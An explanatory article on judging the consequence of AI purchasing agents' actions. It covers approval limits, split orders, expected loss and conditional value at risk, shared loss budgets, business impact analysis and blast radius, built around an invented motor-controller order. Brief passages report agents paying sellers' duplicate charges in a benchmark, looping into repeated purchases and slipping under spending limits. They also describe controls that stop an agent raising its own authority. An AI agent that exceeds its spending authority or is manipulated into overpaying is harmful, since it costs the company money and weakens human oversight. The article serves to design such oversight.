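# How Companies Judge the Consequence of an AI Agent's Business Action: Financial Exposure, Operational Criticality, Supplier Concentration, Contract Terms and Reversibility

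## Why price alone does not decide when a person should review

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to produce text and take actions in other systems, such as placing an order. Companies use agents to reorder stock, negotiate with suppliers, check invoices and issue refunds. They have to decide which of these actions need human review, in which a person examines a proposed action and approves, changes or refuses it before it takes effect. Reviewing every action would use up most of the time an agent saves, but without any review the company learns of a mistake when the goods or the invoice arrive.

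Companies usually compromise by setting a spending limit. The agent acts alone below it, and a person must approve anything above it. But the price of an action does not measure the harm it can do. Running out of a part that costs a few cents can stop a factory, and an order of ordinary size can commit a company for a year.

### What agents do in purchasing

IBISWorld's *From Automation to Autonomy* distinguishes chatbots, which help a buyer find information, from agents, which use that information to complete a series of tasks across the company's systems. Its examples are modest, such as checking purchase requests against policy and flagging contracts close to renewal. *Redesigning Supply Chains for Autonomous AI Agents* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that goes further by placing replenishment orders, picking suppliers within set parameters and sometimes authorising payment. A buyer can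 ignore a bad recommendation, but once the software has sent an order, the supplier may already be acting on it.

Much of the work is clerical. The Danish wholesaler Lemvigh-Müller sends about 175,000 purchase orders a year to more than 2,000 suppliers. About 60 percent of the confirmations come back as unstructured documents, and handling them mostly meant having someone check a PDF against the original order. According to SAP's *AI Agents to Take Over 100,000 Manual Order Confirmations at Lemvigh‑Müller* (2026), a vendor's account of its own customer, agents now do this checking and update the price, quantity and delivery date in the company's records. The project took ten weeks from first tests to daily use.

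Other agents negotiate binding terms, and Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telephone company Vodafone use them at scale, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (July 2026). Walmart began with contracts too small to justify a buyer's time, using software from the Californian company Pactum. It reached deals with about 68 percent of the suppliers it approached and saved 3 percent on average, according to Lidovky.cz's *Umělá inteligence nahrazuje už i nákupčí. S revolucí začal řetězec Walmart*. Pactum now says on its website that its bots have extended Walmart's payment terms across thousands of suppliers. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) repeats this claim without confirming it.

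The sums may also be growing. Vladimir Keil runs Lio, a start-up that sells purchasing agents. According to 鲍's summary in *a16z对话* of an October 2026 podcast, Keil said that his customers at first have a person confirm each round of a negotiation. As they come to trust the agent, they extend its authority from thousands of dollars to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands. Keil has a commercial interest in this claim, and he did not say how many customers have reached the highest amounts.

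### Limits written for employees

An approval limit is the most a person or agent may commit the company to spend without further approval. Organisations wrote these limits for staff, with low limits for junior buyers and higher ones for senior staff. The United Nations Development Programme delegates purchasing authority by level, and its *Procurement Overview* records a recent increase in the limits to account for inflation since 2016.

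Monetary limits now apply to agents too. Walmart's new tools let shoppers set a spending limit for an agent or insist on approving each purchase, according to The Indian Express' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. Walmart compared the arrangement to adding an authorised user to a credit card, and the limits might be $50, $100 or $200, according to tv3.lt's *Pirks už jus, bet su jūsų nustatyta riba*. For businesses, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends defining high-consequence actions, such as a purchase or bid above a certain monetary value, and building in points where the agent stops for a person to review.

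Companies have good reasons to rely on price. Every order has one, nobody has to estimate it, and a computer can instantly compare it with a limit. But a price limit was never the only check on employees. A buyer places a handful of orders a day, remembers last week's, and talks to colleagues who might ask why the company is suddenly buying from someone else. Zhang points out that purchasing controls assume human review cycles, and that decisions which once took hours or days can now take seconds. Gieger and Metzger (2026) similarly say in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* that the response to a supply disruption can shrink from days to minutes. Metzger heads industry AI at the software company SAP and favours the change, yet the article warns that a badly governed system can make wrong decisions faster and on a larger scale.

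A limit per order can miss overspending that comes from many small orders. In *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown describes a hypothetical agent that is told to buy 10 chairs at $100 each but goes into a loop and buys one chair 1,000 times. The bill rises from $1,000 to $100,000, though no single order exceeds $100. A cap on total spending over a rolling period would catch the loop, but a limit per order would catch it only if set below $100, which would stop the agent from buying any chairs at all.

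A consultant's glossary entry, *Authorization Limits*, describes teams that split their spending into $49,000 pieces to avoid the vice-president's approval required above $50,000. An agent that places small, frequent reorders can produce the same pattern without anyone intending it.

### Cheap parts and large losses

Even if a company fixes the counting problem, price is still a poor measure, because what the company pays for something is weak evidence of what it would lose without it. David Simchi-Levi, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked with Ford to estimate how much profit it would lose if any one of its suppliers suddenly stopped delivering. His paper *Managing Risks and Disruptions in Automotive Supply Chain* describes Ford as using 35 billion parts a year to make six million cars and trucks. MIT News reported that the study found no correlation between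 the profit Ford would lose and the total amount it spent with the supplier. The suppliers whose failure would hurt Ford most provided relatively cheap components.

One reason is that companies already protect themselves against the loss of expensive parts. Simchi-Levi told SupplyChainBrain, a trade publication, that they often have ample stock and alternative suppliers for big-ticket items, but no such backup for valves costing a few dollars or o-rings costing a few cents. The risk is therefore concentrated where companies spend little. The Ford finding covers only one carmaker's suppliers and concerns annual spending rather than the price of a single order. But a limit per order also assumes that lower spending means lower risk, which Ford's figures contradict.

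Nexperia makes basic chips that sell for one or two cents each and go into airbags, window lifters and engine controls. In October 2025, the Dutch authorities moved against the company's Chinese management, and Beijing halted exports of chips that Nexperia packages in China. Honda reported 110,000 fewer vehicles for 2025 because of the crisis, according to Industriemagazin's *Nexperia-Krise*. Honda also extended a shutdown of three Chinese plants in January 2026, though Világgazdaság's *Képtelen visszaállni a termelésre a magyarok egyik kedvenc autómárkája* (2026) notes that the company did not officially link the extension to Nexperia. No AI agent was involved, but the case gives a sense of how far a loss can exceed a price. An agent that moves orders for such a chip from one supplier to another is handling purchases that no spending limit would flag.

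A small purchase can carry a large risk if the agent can change the supplier, the delivery date or the length of the contract as well as the price. Keil argues that even an imperfect negotiating agent carries almost no risk on purchases under $50,000, because large companies did not bother to negotiate them before agents, and some negotiation is better than none. That is persuasive when the agent can change only the price. But Keil also says, in the interview that 鲍 reports, that one part arriving two weeks late can delay a large project and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

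A large order may also need no review at all, such as a reorder of something the factory uses every week from a supplier who takes back unopened boxes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* acknowledges that stopping for a person reduces speed and scale. Reviewing large, harmless orders also leaves reviewers with less attention for small, dangerous ones.

### Consequence and likelihood

The consequence of an action is what follows if it turns out to be wrong. This is separate from the likelihood that it is wrong, which is what companies usually mean when they discuss an agent's "accuracy". Inteq Group's *Higher AI Accuracy Does Not Justify More Autonomy* gives the example of an agent that wires out the proceeds of house sales. At 99.99 percent accuracy, the agent misdirects one wire in ten thousand. The money is effectively unrecoverable and may be everything a family received for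 its home. Greater accuracy would make such losses rarer but no less severe. The paper concludes that a person should release the wire at any level of accuracy, but the arithmetic alone doesn't support this, since people also misdirect wires and the comparison needs their error rate.

Some published rules keep the two apart. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent passes a decision to a person when any one of three conditions holds:

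- *p* < *τ*, where *p* is the estimated chance of success and *τ* is the lowest chance the company accepts
- the action belongs to a set of irreversible actions
- cost > *B*, where *B* is the sum the agent may spend alone

Only the first condition concerns likelihood, and any one condition is enough to require review, so even a very confident agent has to stop before an irreversible action. The problem is that the book lists "making purchases" as an example of an irreversible action. Read literally, the rule sends every order to a person and leaves a purchasing agent little to do. Many orders are easy to cancel for a day or two and expensive to cancel after that, and a yes-or-no label leaves out this change.

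Another approach is to grade whole agents. Mondaq's *AI Agents Shouldn’t Go Where Humans Cannot See* places them on two scales, complexity and consequence, with payments and important commercial decisions near the top of the consequence scale. This helps a company decide which projects deserve caution, but the company still needs to judge each action, because the same purchasing agent may reorder printer paper and, minutes later, commit the company to a single supplier.

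A company also has a direct interest in judging correctly when a person should review an agent's action, because it usually bears the risk under its contract for the software. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) explains that vendors tend to supply the service "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy.

### Five questions that companies already ask

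The people who could judge an action's consequence mostly work for the company already, in different departments.

Finance staff ask about financial exposure, which is the money the company could lose through an action, including later commitments and charges. That loss may far exceed the price. Foley's *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions* (2026) describes an agent that misreads duplicated demand data and orders too much stock. The manufacturer then pays to store the excess, writes down its value and argues with suppliers over cancellations.

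Continuity planners, who prepare a business for interruptions, look at operational criticality, which is how much of the business stops or suffers, and how soon, if what the action touches fails. Foley gives the example of an agent that relies on outdated supplier data, trims safety stock to free up cash, and leaves a production line without parts when demand arrives.

Purchasing managers worry about supplier concentration, which is how far the company depends on one supplier, or on one source behind several suppliers. Three distributors offer little protection if they all buy the same chip from the same plant.

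Lawyers look at an action's contractual implications, which are the rights and duties it creates, changes, triggers or gives up. Zhang imagines an agent that responds to a shortage by moving orders to a second supplier. The parts arrive on time, but under different warranty terms and dispute procedures, which the company discovers weeks later when defects appear.

Reversibility is whether an action's effects can be undone, how completely, by when and at what cost. No single department is the obvious one to assess it, because lawyers know the cancellation clause, finance staff know the charge, and factory staff know how long it would take to go back to the old part.

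These questions overlap, and a single cancellation charge is relevant to three of them. Companies also asked them before they used AI agents. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons describe how customers examine a supplier's resilience, security and compliance more closely when the software is critical to their business, often through criticality assessments. They say these checks then affect how the contract divides risk. Agents change the timing, because someone has to ask the questions about a single order just before it goes out.

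Recent proposals for agents each consider some of these factors. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) bases human control in a bank on the amount, reversibility and a general level of risk, but leaves the thresholds to future work. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a $45,000 order goes to a manager because it is irreversible and exceeds a $10,000 limit. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) comes closest to addressing contract terms. In its example, a multi-year exclusive contract goes to the procurement director, who sees the terms and the supporting evidence, while routine reorders proceed without human review.

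### The controller case

An invented example shows how the five questions apply to one order. A manufacturer buys motor controllers, electronic units that regulate electric motors, from suppliers A, B and C. Its AI purchasing agent finds that supplier A will give a discount if it gets all the business, and proposes a monthly order on those terms.

| Fact | Figure |
|---|---|
| Agent's approval limit | $25,000 per order |
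| Proposed order | $20,000 a month, all from supplier A |
| Discount | $14,400 a year |
| Present shares of purchases | A 40%, B 35%, C 25% |
| Minimum purchase | $240,000 over 12 months |
| Cancellation | Free for 48 hours, then a 30% charge ($72,000) |
| Earnings of the production line that uses the controllers | $40,000 a day |
| Controllers in stock | Enough for 10 days |
| Time to bring in another supplier after the move | 60 days |
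| Chance that supplier A fails | 2% a year |

The 2 percent is the chance that supplier A fails, not the chance that the agent has made a mistake. The agent may have read the offer correctly and found a real discount. Whether the company should accept it depends on the other rows, but the approval limit doesn't reflect any of them. At $20,000, the order is $5,000 under the limit, so it goes out without review and the 48-hour free cancellation period begins. A manager who looks through the agent's orders once a week will probably find this one after that period has ended.

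## Financial exposure beyond the purchase price

The agent's approval limit covers only the $20,000 price of its order for motor controllers. The company needs four other amounts to work out how much money is at risk.

### Five amounts for one order

The price is what the company pays for this month's controllers. The total commitment is everything it has promised to pay. Supplier A's offer requires a year of purchases, so that total is $240,000. Neither amount is in itself a loss, since the company receives controllers for its money and will probably use them.

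The loss from a wrong action depends on the mistake and on when someone notices it. If the agent orders the wrong model and supplier A takes the boxes back for a 10 percent fee, the company loses $2,000. If the whole agreement was a mistake and the company finds out after the 48-hour free cancellation period, the cancellation charge is $72,000, more than three times the price of the order.

The last two amounts combine these losses with their likelihood. Imagine 100 equally likely outcomes, with odds invented for this example. In 95 of them the order is right, or someone catches the error in time, and the company loses nothing. In four it pays the $2,000 fee, and in one it pays the $72,000 charge. The expected loss is the average over all 100:

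(95 × $0 + 4 × $2,000 + 1 × $72,000) ÷ 100 = $800

No single outcome costs $800, and the figure gives no hint that one of them costs 90 times as much. Conditional value at risk shows more of this danger, because it is the average loss in the worst cases only, here the worst 5 percent:

(4 × $2,000 + 1 × $72,000) ÷ 5 = $16,000

*Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) gives a formula for short lists of outcomes like this one, including when the cut-off falls within a group of equal losses. For instance, the worst 3 percent consist of the $72,000 charge and two of the four $2,000 fees, for an average of about $25,300. The average depends heavily on the cut-off. It is $8,000 for the worst 10 percent and $72,000 for the worst 1 percent, which is the charge alone.

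Banks have long used a related measure, value at risk, which is the smallest amount that covers a chosen share of outcomes. For the controller order, value at risk at 95 percent is $0, because 95 of the 100 outcomes cost nothing. If the cancellation charge were $720,000, value at risk would still be $0, but the average of the worst five outcomes would rise to $145,600. Rockafellar and Uryasev criticise value at risk because it does not reflect the size of losses beyond the threshold. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, discuss much the same remedy under the name expected shortfall.

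| Amount | Controller case | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $20,000 | Whether this month's budget can cover the invoice |
| Total commitment | $240,000 | Who has the authority to agree |
| Loss if wrong | $2,000 or $72,000 | How much a particular mistake would cost |
| Expected loss | $800 | Whether a rule for many similar orders pays off |
| Conditional value at risk | $16,000 | How much to set aside for rare, bad results |

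Expected loss works best for decisions that a company makes many times. Over 1,000 similar and independent agreements, a company would lose about $800,000, which it could compare with the discounts it gained or the cost of having people review the orders. A company that makes only one such agreement won't lose the average amount. If it has $50,000 in the bank, it can pay the return fee many times over but can't pay the $72,000 cancellation charge. It should look at that charge directly, because the $16,000 is also an average and would be misleading too.

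### What counts towards an approval limit

Organisations usually use a delegation-of-authority table to set out who may approve which amounts. Public bodies often publish theirs, and the tables differ in which amount the approval limit applies to.

Under San Jacinto College's *Procedure III.3007.B.a, Contract Authority*, a vice-chancellor may sign contracts worth less than $100,000, and larger ones need the board's approval. The college calculates a contract's value over its full term, including automatic renewals but not optional ones. The controller agreement would count as $240,000 on its first day and go to the board.

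The US Postal Service's *2-41.2 Reviews and Approvals of Contract Awards, Modifications and Terminations* told contracting officers to estimate a contract's probable total value, including options and renewals. This estimate comes closer than San Jacinto's figure to what the organisation will end up spending, but a buyer who wants to avoid a review has a reason to estimate low. San Jacinto's rule is easier for software to apply because the number comes straight from the contract.

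Some approval tables are also based partly on contract length. The University of Vermont's *Purchase Order and Contract Approval Requirements* (2007) required more sign-offs for any contract longer than five years, whatever its value, than for a three-to-five-year contract worth less than $250,000.

Changes to existing contracts need a separate rule, because an agent could raise a contract's value in small steps. San Jacinto requires approval for the revised total when a change raises the value. The Maryland Department of General Services' *DGS OSP BPW Approval Authority Chart* (2024) requires the state's Board of Public Works to approve a change of any size if it takes the contract's total above $200,000 and the board has never approved the contract before. For example, the board would have to approve an extra $500 on a $199,800 contract it had not approved before.

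The table in the California Department of General Services' *Purchasing Authority Approval* applies its limits per transaction. A company that copies this wording for an agent has to define "transaction". The controller purchase is worth $20,000 if a transaction means the monthly order, and $240,000 if it means the agreement.

A table of costs can't include a contract that hasn't been agreed yet. The IRS, the US tax agency, bought a system for tracking its contract spending at an introductory price of $500,000 for six months. According to FedScoop's *Watchdog*, a later contract with the same vendor cost $4.5 million for 12 months, or 4.5 times as much per month. The agency now plans to shut the system down. An agent comparing introductory offers would have recorded the $500,000 correctly but missed most of the eventual cost.

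### Small differences on invoices

A second kind of limit applies when the invoice arrives. Companies compare each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, and many pay automatically if the difference is within a set tolerance. This saves staff from chasing trivial discrepancies, but it also lets a supplier overcharge by up to the tolerance without anyone checking. If the controller company allowed 5 percent, supplier A could add $1,000 to each monthly invoice. Over a year, the extra $12,000 would cancel most of the $14,400 discount.

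A tighter tolerance for prices above the quote catches more overcharging but also stops more honest invoices. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) uses simulated purchases to test fraud detection for agents that make payments. Its fraudulent overcharges ran from 15 to 70 percent above the quote. A 15 percent tolerance would stop 14.6 percent of its honest purchases. A 45 percent tolerance would stop only 4.8 percent of them but would let through any overcharge below that level. The honest and fraudulent price increases overlap by design, so the figures show why a single tolerance can fail but don't measure how often real suppliers overcharge.

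A tolerance also doesn't stop an agent from paying the same correct bill twice. In the same simulated data, 20.3 percent of payments fail, the agent retries 70 percent of those, and 65 percent of the retries result in a double payment. That is about nine double payments per 100 attempts, without any fraud.

*Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested agents against sellers that tried to cheat them. Repeat charges and prices above the list price made up 112 of the 141 successful or attempted scams it recorded. A buyer can catch both by checking its receipts and the list price before it pays. When sellers asked for a second payment for the same data, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same developer, paid every time. The paper recommends basing an agent's spending authority on the measured performance of its model, so a company should reconsider that authority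 when it changes models.

### Split orders and rolling totals

Twelve orders of $20,000 each fall under a $25,000 limit, although they total $240,000. Auditors have looked for this pattern among human buyers for decades. The Palm Beach County Office of Inspector General's *Splitting Purchases* (2025) defines a split purchase as intentionally dividing a purchase to stay within a limit. It lists warning signs, including similar orders to one supplier just under the limit and purchases of the same goods by several cardholders in one department.

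Split purchases can total large sums. An audit of purchase cards at the US Department of Veterans Affairs found about 226,000 potential split purchases worth more than $560 million in 2019, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. Another edition of the report gives an example from the department, in which a cardholder bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900 and, 22 minutes later, bought 16 more from the same vendor at the same price.

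Intent to split a purchase is hard to prove even when the totals are clear. South Africa's auditor-general found that the transport department had bought livestreaming and media services through seven contracts worth between R830,000 and R997,050. Each was below the R1 million threshold for open bidding, and together they totalled R6.795 million. The department told the auditors that the contracts were for separate events and that it had not known in advance what those events would need, according to The Citizen's *Old tender tricks recycled as R6.8m transport department contracts questioned*. The auditor-general pointed out that the department's own purchasing plan had estimated its media needs at R9.34 million.

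To decide whether an AI agent's separate orders count as one purchase, it makes more sense to ask what the company knew when it placed them than what the agent intended. Some rules for human buyers already work this way. *Split Purchases*, a state purchasing rule, describes an employee who needs two $3,500 computers within a month and orders them separately to avoid a $5,000 limit. The orders count as one purchase because the employee knew about both needs at the time. LSU Health New Orleans' *"Splitting" Purchases* tells staff who use ten of an item each month to seek bids for the year's supply. A purchasing agent usually has a demand forecast, so the company can add up the forecast orders before the agent places the first one.

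Software that looks for splitting may miss the controller orders. The purchasing-software company Coupa sells an alert for split requests, and its *Predicting the future of business spend, faster* explains that the alert filters out recurring invoices from users whose job is to order things on demand. This prevents many false alarms about people, but a reordering agent's job is also to place recurring orders on demand, so the filter could hide the agent's splits.

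A company can keep a rolling total of what an agent has spent over, say, the past 90 days, and send an order to a person for review if it would take the total above a limit. This is harder to get around than a calendar-month budget, which an agent can use up on 31 January and again on 1 February. Totals per supplier catch repeated orders to one supplier but miss a purchase split among several, so the company also needs a total per item. The totals have to include every agent that buys the item, because a purchase can also be split among agents. Auditors compare several cardholders for the same reason.

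However, rolling totals leave out future orders, so they are too slow for the controller case. Suppose the company allows $50,000 per supplier in any 90 days. The agent's orders go out on days 1, 31 and 61, and the third brings the total to $60,000 and stops for review, almost two months after the free cancellation period ended. To catch the agreement in time, the company must count the full $240,000 when the agent places the first order. It also needs the rolling total to catch loops and repeated small orders that no contract ties together.

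### Budgets shared by several agents

Limits on individual agents can also fail when many agents react to the same event. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, in a company that would tolerate $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. A warning of rising prices made all the agents more likely to buy at the same time. Every order stayed within its agent's limit, but unrecoverable losses exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging about $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance. Losses stayed within the tolerance with 10 agents but reached 48 times that amount with 1,000. The simulation kept the tolerance at $250,000 throughout, though a company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably accept a larger total.

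Mohammadi proposes a shared budget for losses. Before an agent places an order, the system estimates what the company would lose after cancelling, returning or reselling whatever it could, and reserves that amount from the budget. If too little of the budget remains, the system blocks the order. The shared budget kept every run within the tolerance, and agents couldn't evade it by splitting orders, because many small orders use as much of the budget as one large one. The budget let through all the routine orders before the price warning but blocked 86 percent of the orders after it, some of which may have been good purchases.

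How well a limit works also depends on when losses and spending are counted. Mohammadi also tried a switch that stops all agents once observed losses reach the tolerance. When reporting was delayed, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance before the switch worked. *APEX* (2026), a system that controls agents' payments for online services, calculates each day's spending from completed payments. That is reasonable when payment is immediate, but for goods that suppliers invoice after 30 days, the total would show almost nothing for the first month. In its experiments, *APEX* reduced spending by 27.3 percent, or $150, but let only 52.8 percent of requests through. The $150 is a real saving only if the blocked requests were worth less than they cost, which a spending cap doesn't measure.

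Companies can combine these limits. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a system that checks each transaction's size, the budget, the recipient and whether the payment is the first of its kind. If any check fails, the system asks a person to decide. Raising a limit requires the owner's biometric confirmation, such as a fingerprint, so an agent can't increase its own authority. Wang sets a target of blocking at least 90 percent of unauthorised payments while stopping no more than 5 percent of legitimate ones, and describes how to test it.

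A shared budget can reserve too little for each order. Mohammadi reserves the loss that an order should stay within 95 percent of the time, which is usually called value at risk. For the controller order that figure is $0, so the agent could make any number of such agreements without using the budget. Adding the figures for separate orders can also understate their combined risk. Two independent orders with the same odds have almost a 10 percent chance of some loss, and their combined value at risk is $2,000, although each has a value at risk of $0. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that the combined conditional value at risk of several orders is never more than the sum of their separate figures, even if one event causes all the losses. Reserving the controller order's conditional value at risk, $16,000, for each agreement would therefore be safer if the odds are right, but the budget would run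 out sooner.

### Losses that never appear on the order

The purchase price is a poor guide to the loss in each of Foley's hypothetical cases, although Foley gives no figures. The manufacturer whose agent ordered too much stock may recover part of the price by using or reselling the goods, or its other costs may push the total loss above the price. The agent that trimmed safety stock spent nothing at the time, so no spending limit applied, but it still caused a loss that depends on how long the production line is stopped.

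In the third case, a logistics agent mistakes a delay in the data for a delay in the delivery and pays for emergency air transport. The original shipment then arrives on time. The entire loss is the cost of the air freight, which a limit on the price of the goods would not cover. Foley therefore recommends requiring review above set quantities and for certain changes of route, as well as above set dollar amounts.

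The company can't assume that its software vendor will pay for such mistakes. Foley warns that standard contracts often limit the vendor's liability to the fees paid, which may be only a year's subscription. They may also exclude consequential damages (indirect losses such as lost production). A finance department estimating exposure should count on little or no recovery from the vendor unless its contract provides for it.

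### Where the estimates are weakest

The price, total commitment, cancellation charge and return fee come from documents, but the probabilities usually don't. Few companies have records of 100 comparable agreements, let alone enough expensive mistakes to know whether one in 100 or two in 100 would end in a late cancellation. If one of the four $2,000 outcomes became a second $72,000 outcome, the expected loss would rise from $800 to $1,500 and the average of the worst five from $16,000 to $30,000. This change of one percentage point nearly doubles both figures, yet nobody could detect it from a few months of orders. It would be more honest to report a range, or to give the $72,000 and say that its likelihood is unknown.

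Some harms also have no agreed price. Mohammadi allows separate budgets for money, lost data, interruptions and legal exposure when a company can't convert them into one unit. This avoids false precision, but someone still has to decide how much lost data is as serious as a $72,000 charge.

The largest omission in the controller case is the $40,000 a day that the production line would stop earning if the controllers ran out. The company could estimate this exposure, but all 100 outcomes assume that supplier A delivers.

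## Operational criticality of what the action touches

If supplier A stops delivering, the factory can run for 10 days on the controllers it has in stock. After that the production line stops, and the company loses $40,000 a day. The purchase order shows neither figure, so an agent that reads only the order can't tell that it is more critical than a $20,000 order for office chairs. The company's continuity planners may already have both figures, because they need them to decide what to restore first after a fire or a computer failure.

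### How planners estimate the harm

Planners use a business impact analysis, which estimates how the harm from an interruption grows over time. The international standard ISO 22301 sets general requirements for continuity planning, and a companion guide, ISO's *Security and resilience* (2021), covers the analysis itself. ISO confirmed the guide as current in 2025. The standard dates from 2019, and an ISO committee has been reviewing a draft of its replacement. ISO lets companies choose their own method, but the analysis usually includes these steps:

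1. List the activities that deliver the company's products and services, such as running a production line or sending invoices.
2. Find what each activity depends on, including people, machines, software, parts and suppliers.
3. Estimate the harm if the activity stops for an hour, a day and a week.
4. Set the longest interruption the company could tolerate, which ISO calls the maximum tolerable period of disruption.
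5. Set a shorter target for getting the activity running again, called the recovery time objective.

ISO uses a slightly different order, in which senior managers first rank the products and services, and planners then set recovery times for the activities before tracing their dependencies. Planners set the recovery times first so they don't have to map every part and program behind an activity that could stop for a month without much harm.

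In the controller case, the result depends on which interruption the planners examine. The figures below assume that the line runs every day and can't make up lost production later.

| Length of interruption | Loss if the line stops | Loss if controllers stop arriving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $40,000 | $0 |
| 7 days | $280,000 | $0 |
| 14 days | $560,000 | $160,000 |
| 30 days | $1,200,000 | $800,000 |

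If deliveries stop for *t* days, where *t* is more than 10, the loss is $40,000 × (*t* − 10). A planner who checks only the first hour, day and week would record zero loss each time and might rate the deliveries as unimportant. The estimates have to continue past the day the stock runs out.

Suppose the managers decide that the company could survive five days without the line, at a cost of $200,000. Controllers must then start arriving again within 15 days, and the company might aim for 12 to leave a margin. It can't meet that target by changing suppliers, which takes 60 days.

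An article on Mondaq about supplier failures advises manufacturers to know how much stock they hold and how fast they use it. If the factory in the controller case used 25 percent more controllers each day, the same stock would last eight days. The $40,000 is also an estimate. Overtime might recover some of the lost production, while penalties for late deliveries to customers would add to the loss.

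### Recovery targets for computer systems

Purchasing agents also act on databases and ordering systems, which need their own recovery targets. *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010), published by the US standards agency NIST, makes business impact analysis the second of seven planning steps and places it early in a system's development. A company that adds an agent years later therefore needs to repeat the analysis. An ordering system may have been able to stop for two days when buyers could telephone suppliers, but two days may be too long if the agent has replaced most of those buyers.

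*DR Capability Considerations*, from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, defines the recovery time objective as the longest a system can be unavailable before the effect on other systems and business processes becomes unacceptable. The agency allows separate time for checking the restored data. If a company can tolerate eight hours without its ordering system and the checks take two, technicians have six hours to restart it.

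A recovery point objective limits how much recent data a company can lose by setting the point in time before a failure to which it must be able to restore its records. If the system makes a backup every midnight and fails at 4 p.m., the company loses its records of 16 hours of orders. The suppliers still have those orders, but the agent would find no record of them and might place them again. A company that can't accept this needs more frequent backups, even if it can restart the system in minutes.

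Both objectives cover cases where something has stopped or disappeared. An agent can also do harm while every system keeps running, for instance by entering the wrong part number in the catalogue. In NIST's *Using Business Impact Analysis to Inform Risk Prioritization and Response*, Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to data that someone alters or discloses without permission. They recommend keeping the results in a central register, with each system's owner and a rating of how much the organisation depends on the system. For a purchasing agent, this analysis would require planners to estimate the cost of a day of wrong orders as well as a day without orders.

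### The European Union's legal test

The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms in the European Union to identify their critical or important functions. It defines a "critical or important function" as one whose disruption would materially impair the firm's financial performance, or the soundness or continuity of its services. A function also qualifies if its failure or defective performance would materially impair the firm's compliance with its licence terms or with financial services law.

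A daily loss figure leaves out legal consequences. A bank's system for reporting to its regulator may earn nothing, but the bank could breach its legal duties if the reports are wrong. The legal term "defective" performance also covers an agent that keeps a service running but gets the results wrong.

The definition doesn't set a sum of money or a number of hours at which impairment becomes material, so each firm has to justify its own threshold. The Act requires stricter contract terms when an outside technology provider supports a function classified as critical or important. As a manufacturer, the controller company doesn't have to apply the test, but it could use the test's question about legal duties to assess activities such as safety testing.

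### From an activity to a single order

Planners rate how critical each activity is, but an agent acts on an item, a supplier or a record. A dependency map lists which activities need which items and systems, so software can trace the item in the agent's order to every activity that relies on it. The action then gets the rating of the most critical of those activities.

If the agent changes supplier A's delivery address, a spending limit doesn't apply because the change has no price. But the supplier's record is linked to the controllers, and the controllers are linked to the production line, so the change gets the line's rating. If the company also puts a few controllers in showroom displays, the change still gets the line's rating because the highest rating applies. Averaging the ratings of the two activities would make the change look moderately important, even though a wrong address could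 stop the line.

Some of the data on operational criticality may already be in the company's software. ServiceNow's *RTO, RPO, and recovery tiers* describes a product in which business users estimate recovery times and administrators sort applications into tiers based on those estimates. An agent's control system could look up an application's tier before allowing a change to it. Parts and suppliers need similar records, which may have to come from the factory's parts lists.

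If an item takes the highest rating of anything that depends on it, almost everything in a company will be rated critical. Printer paper would be, because the dispatch office prints delivery notes on it and no truck leaves without one. The map is more useful if each link also records how long the activity can continue without the item. The company has 10 days' stock of controllers and can tolerate five days without the line, so the deadline for controllers is 15 days. If dispatch has a month's paper and can email the delivery notes, the paper has no urgent deadline.

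The rating also describes the item, so it stays the same whatever the agent does. Ordering an extra box of controllers and cancelling next month's delivery get the same rating, but only the cancellation could leave the production line without parts. A company that reviews both will waste time on the extra box. It can avoid this by also checking whether an action could reduce or delay the supply of a critical item, or change the item's specification.

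### Why a cheap spare part can rank highest

Maintenance departments rate parts more simply, by what happens when a machine needs one and the storeroom has none. A common scheme has three classes, shown here with invented examples.

| Class | Effect of not having the part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vital | Production stops | A $3 seal for the factory's only press |
| Essential | Production slows, or continues for a short time | A $900 pump with an older pump as backup |
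| Desirable | Production continues | A $4,000 display screen on the factory floor |

Many companies also sort stock by annual spending, with A for the items they spend the most on and C for those they spend the least on. The seal would be vital but in class C, so an agent that uses only the spending classes would give it the least attention. Simchi-Levi's work with Ford revealed the same mistake on a larger scale.

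The effect of a late order also depends on how many spares are in stock. A late order for seals is a nuisance if the storeroom holds 20, but if it holds none, the delay could stop the factory the next time a seal wears out. The class is therefore most useful alongside a current stock count.

### Blast radius

Blast radius is the number of records, systems, people or firms that one wrong action can affect. Criticality measures how badly and how soon the business suffers, so an action can rank high on one and low on the other. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), a press account of Amazon's outages, describes reports of a mandatory meeting at the company about incidents with a "high blast radius".

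| | Low criticality | High criticality |
|---|---|---|
| **Small blast radius** | Reordering paper for one office | Cancelling the next delivery of controllers |
| **Large blast radius** | Changing the logo on emails to 2,000 suppliers | Blocking payments to all 2,000 suppliers |

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its tests of AI agents. "Scale" is how many separate people or things an action directly touches, and "system dependency" is how much other people and systems rely on the affected component. A wrong edit to a company-wide email template touches one file, but everyone who uses the template may repeat the mistake. A company measuring blast radius therefore has to include downstream effects as well as direct targets.

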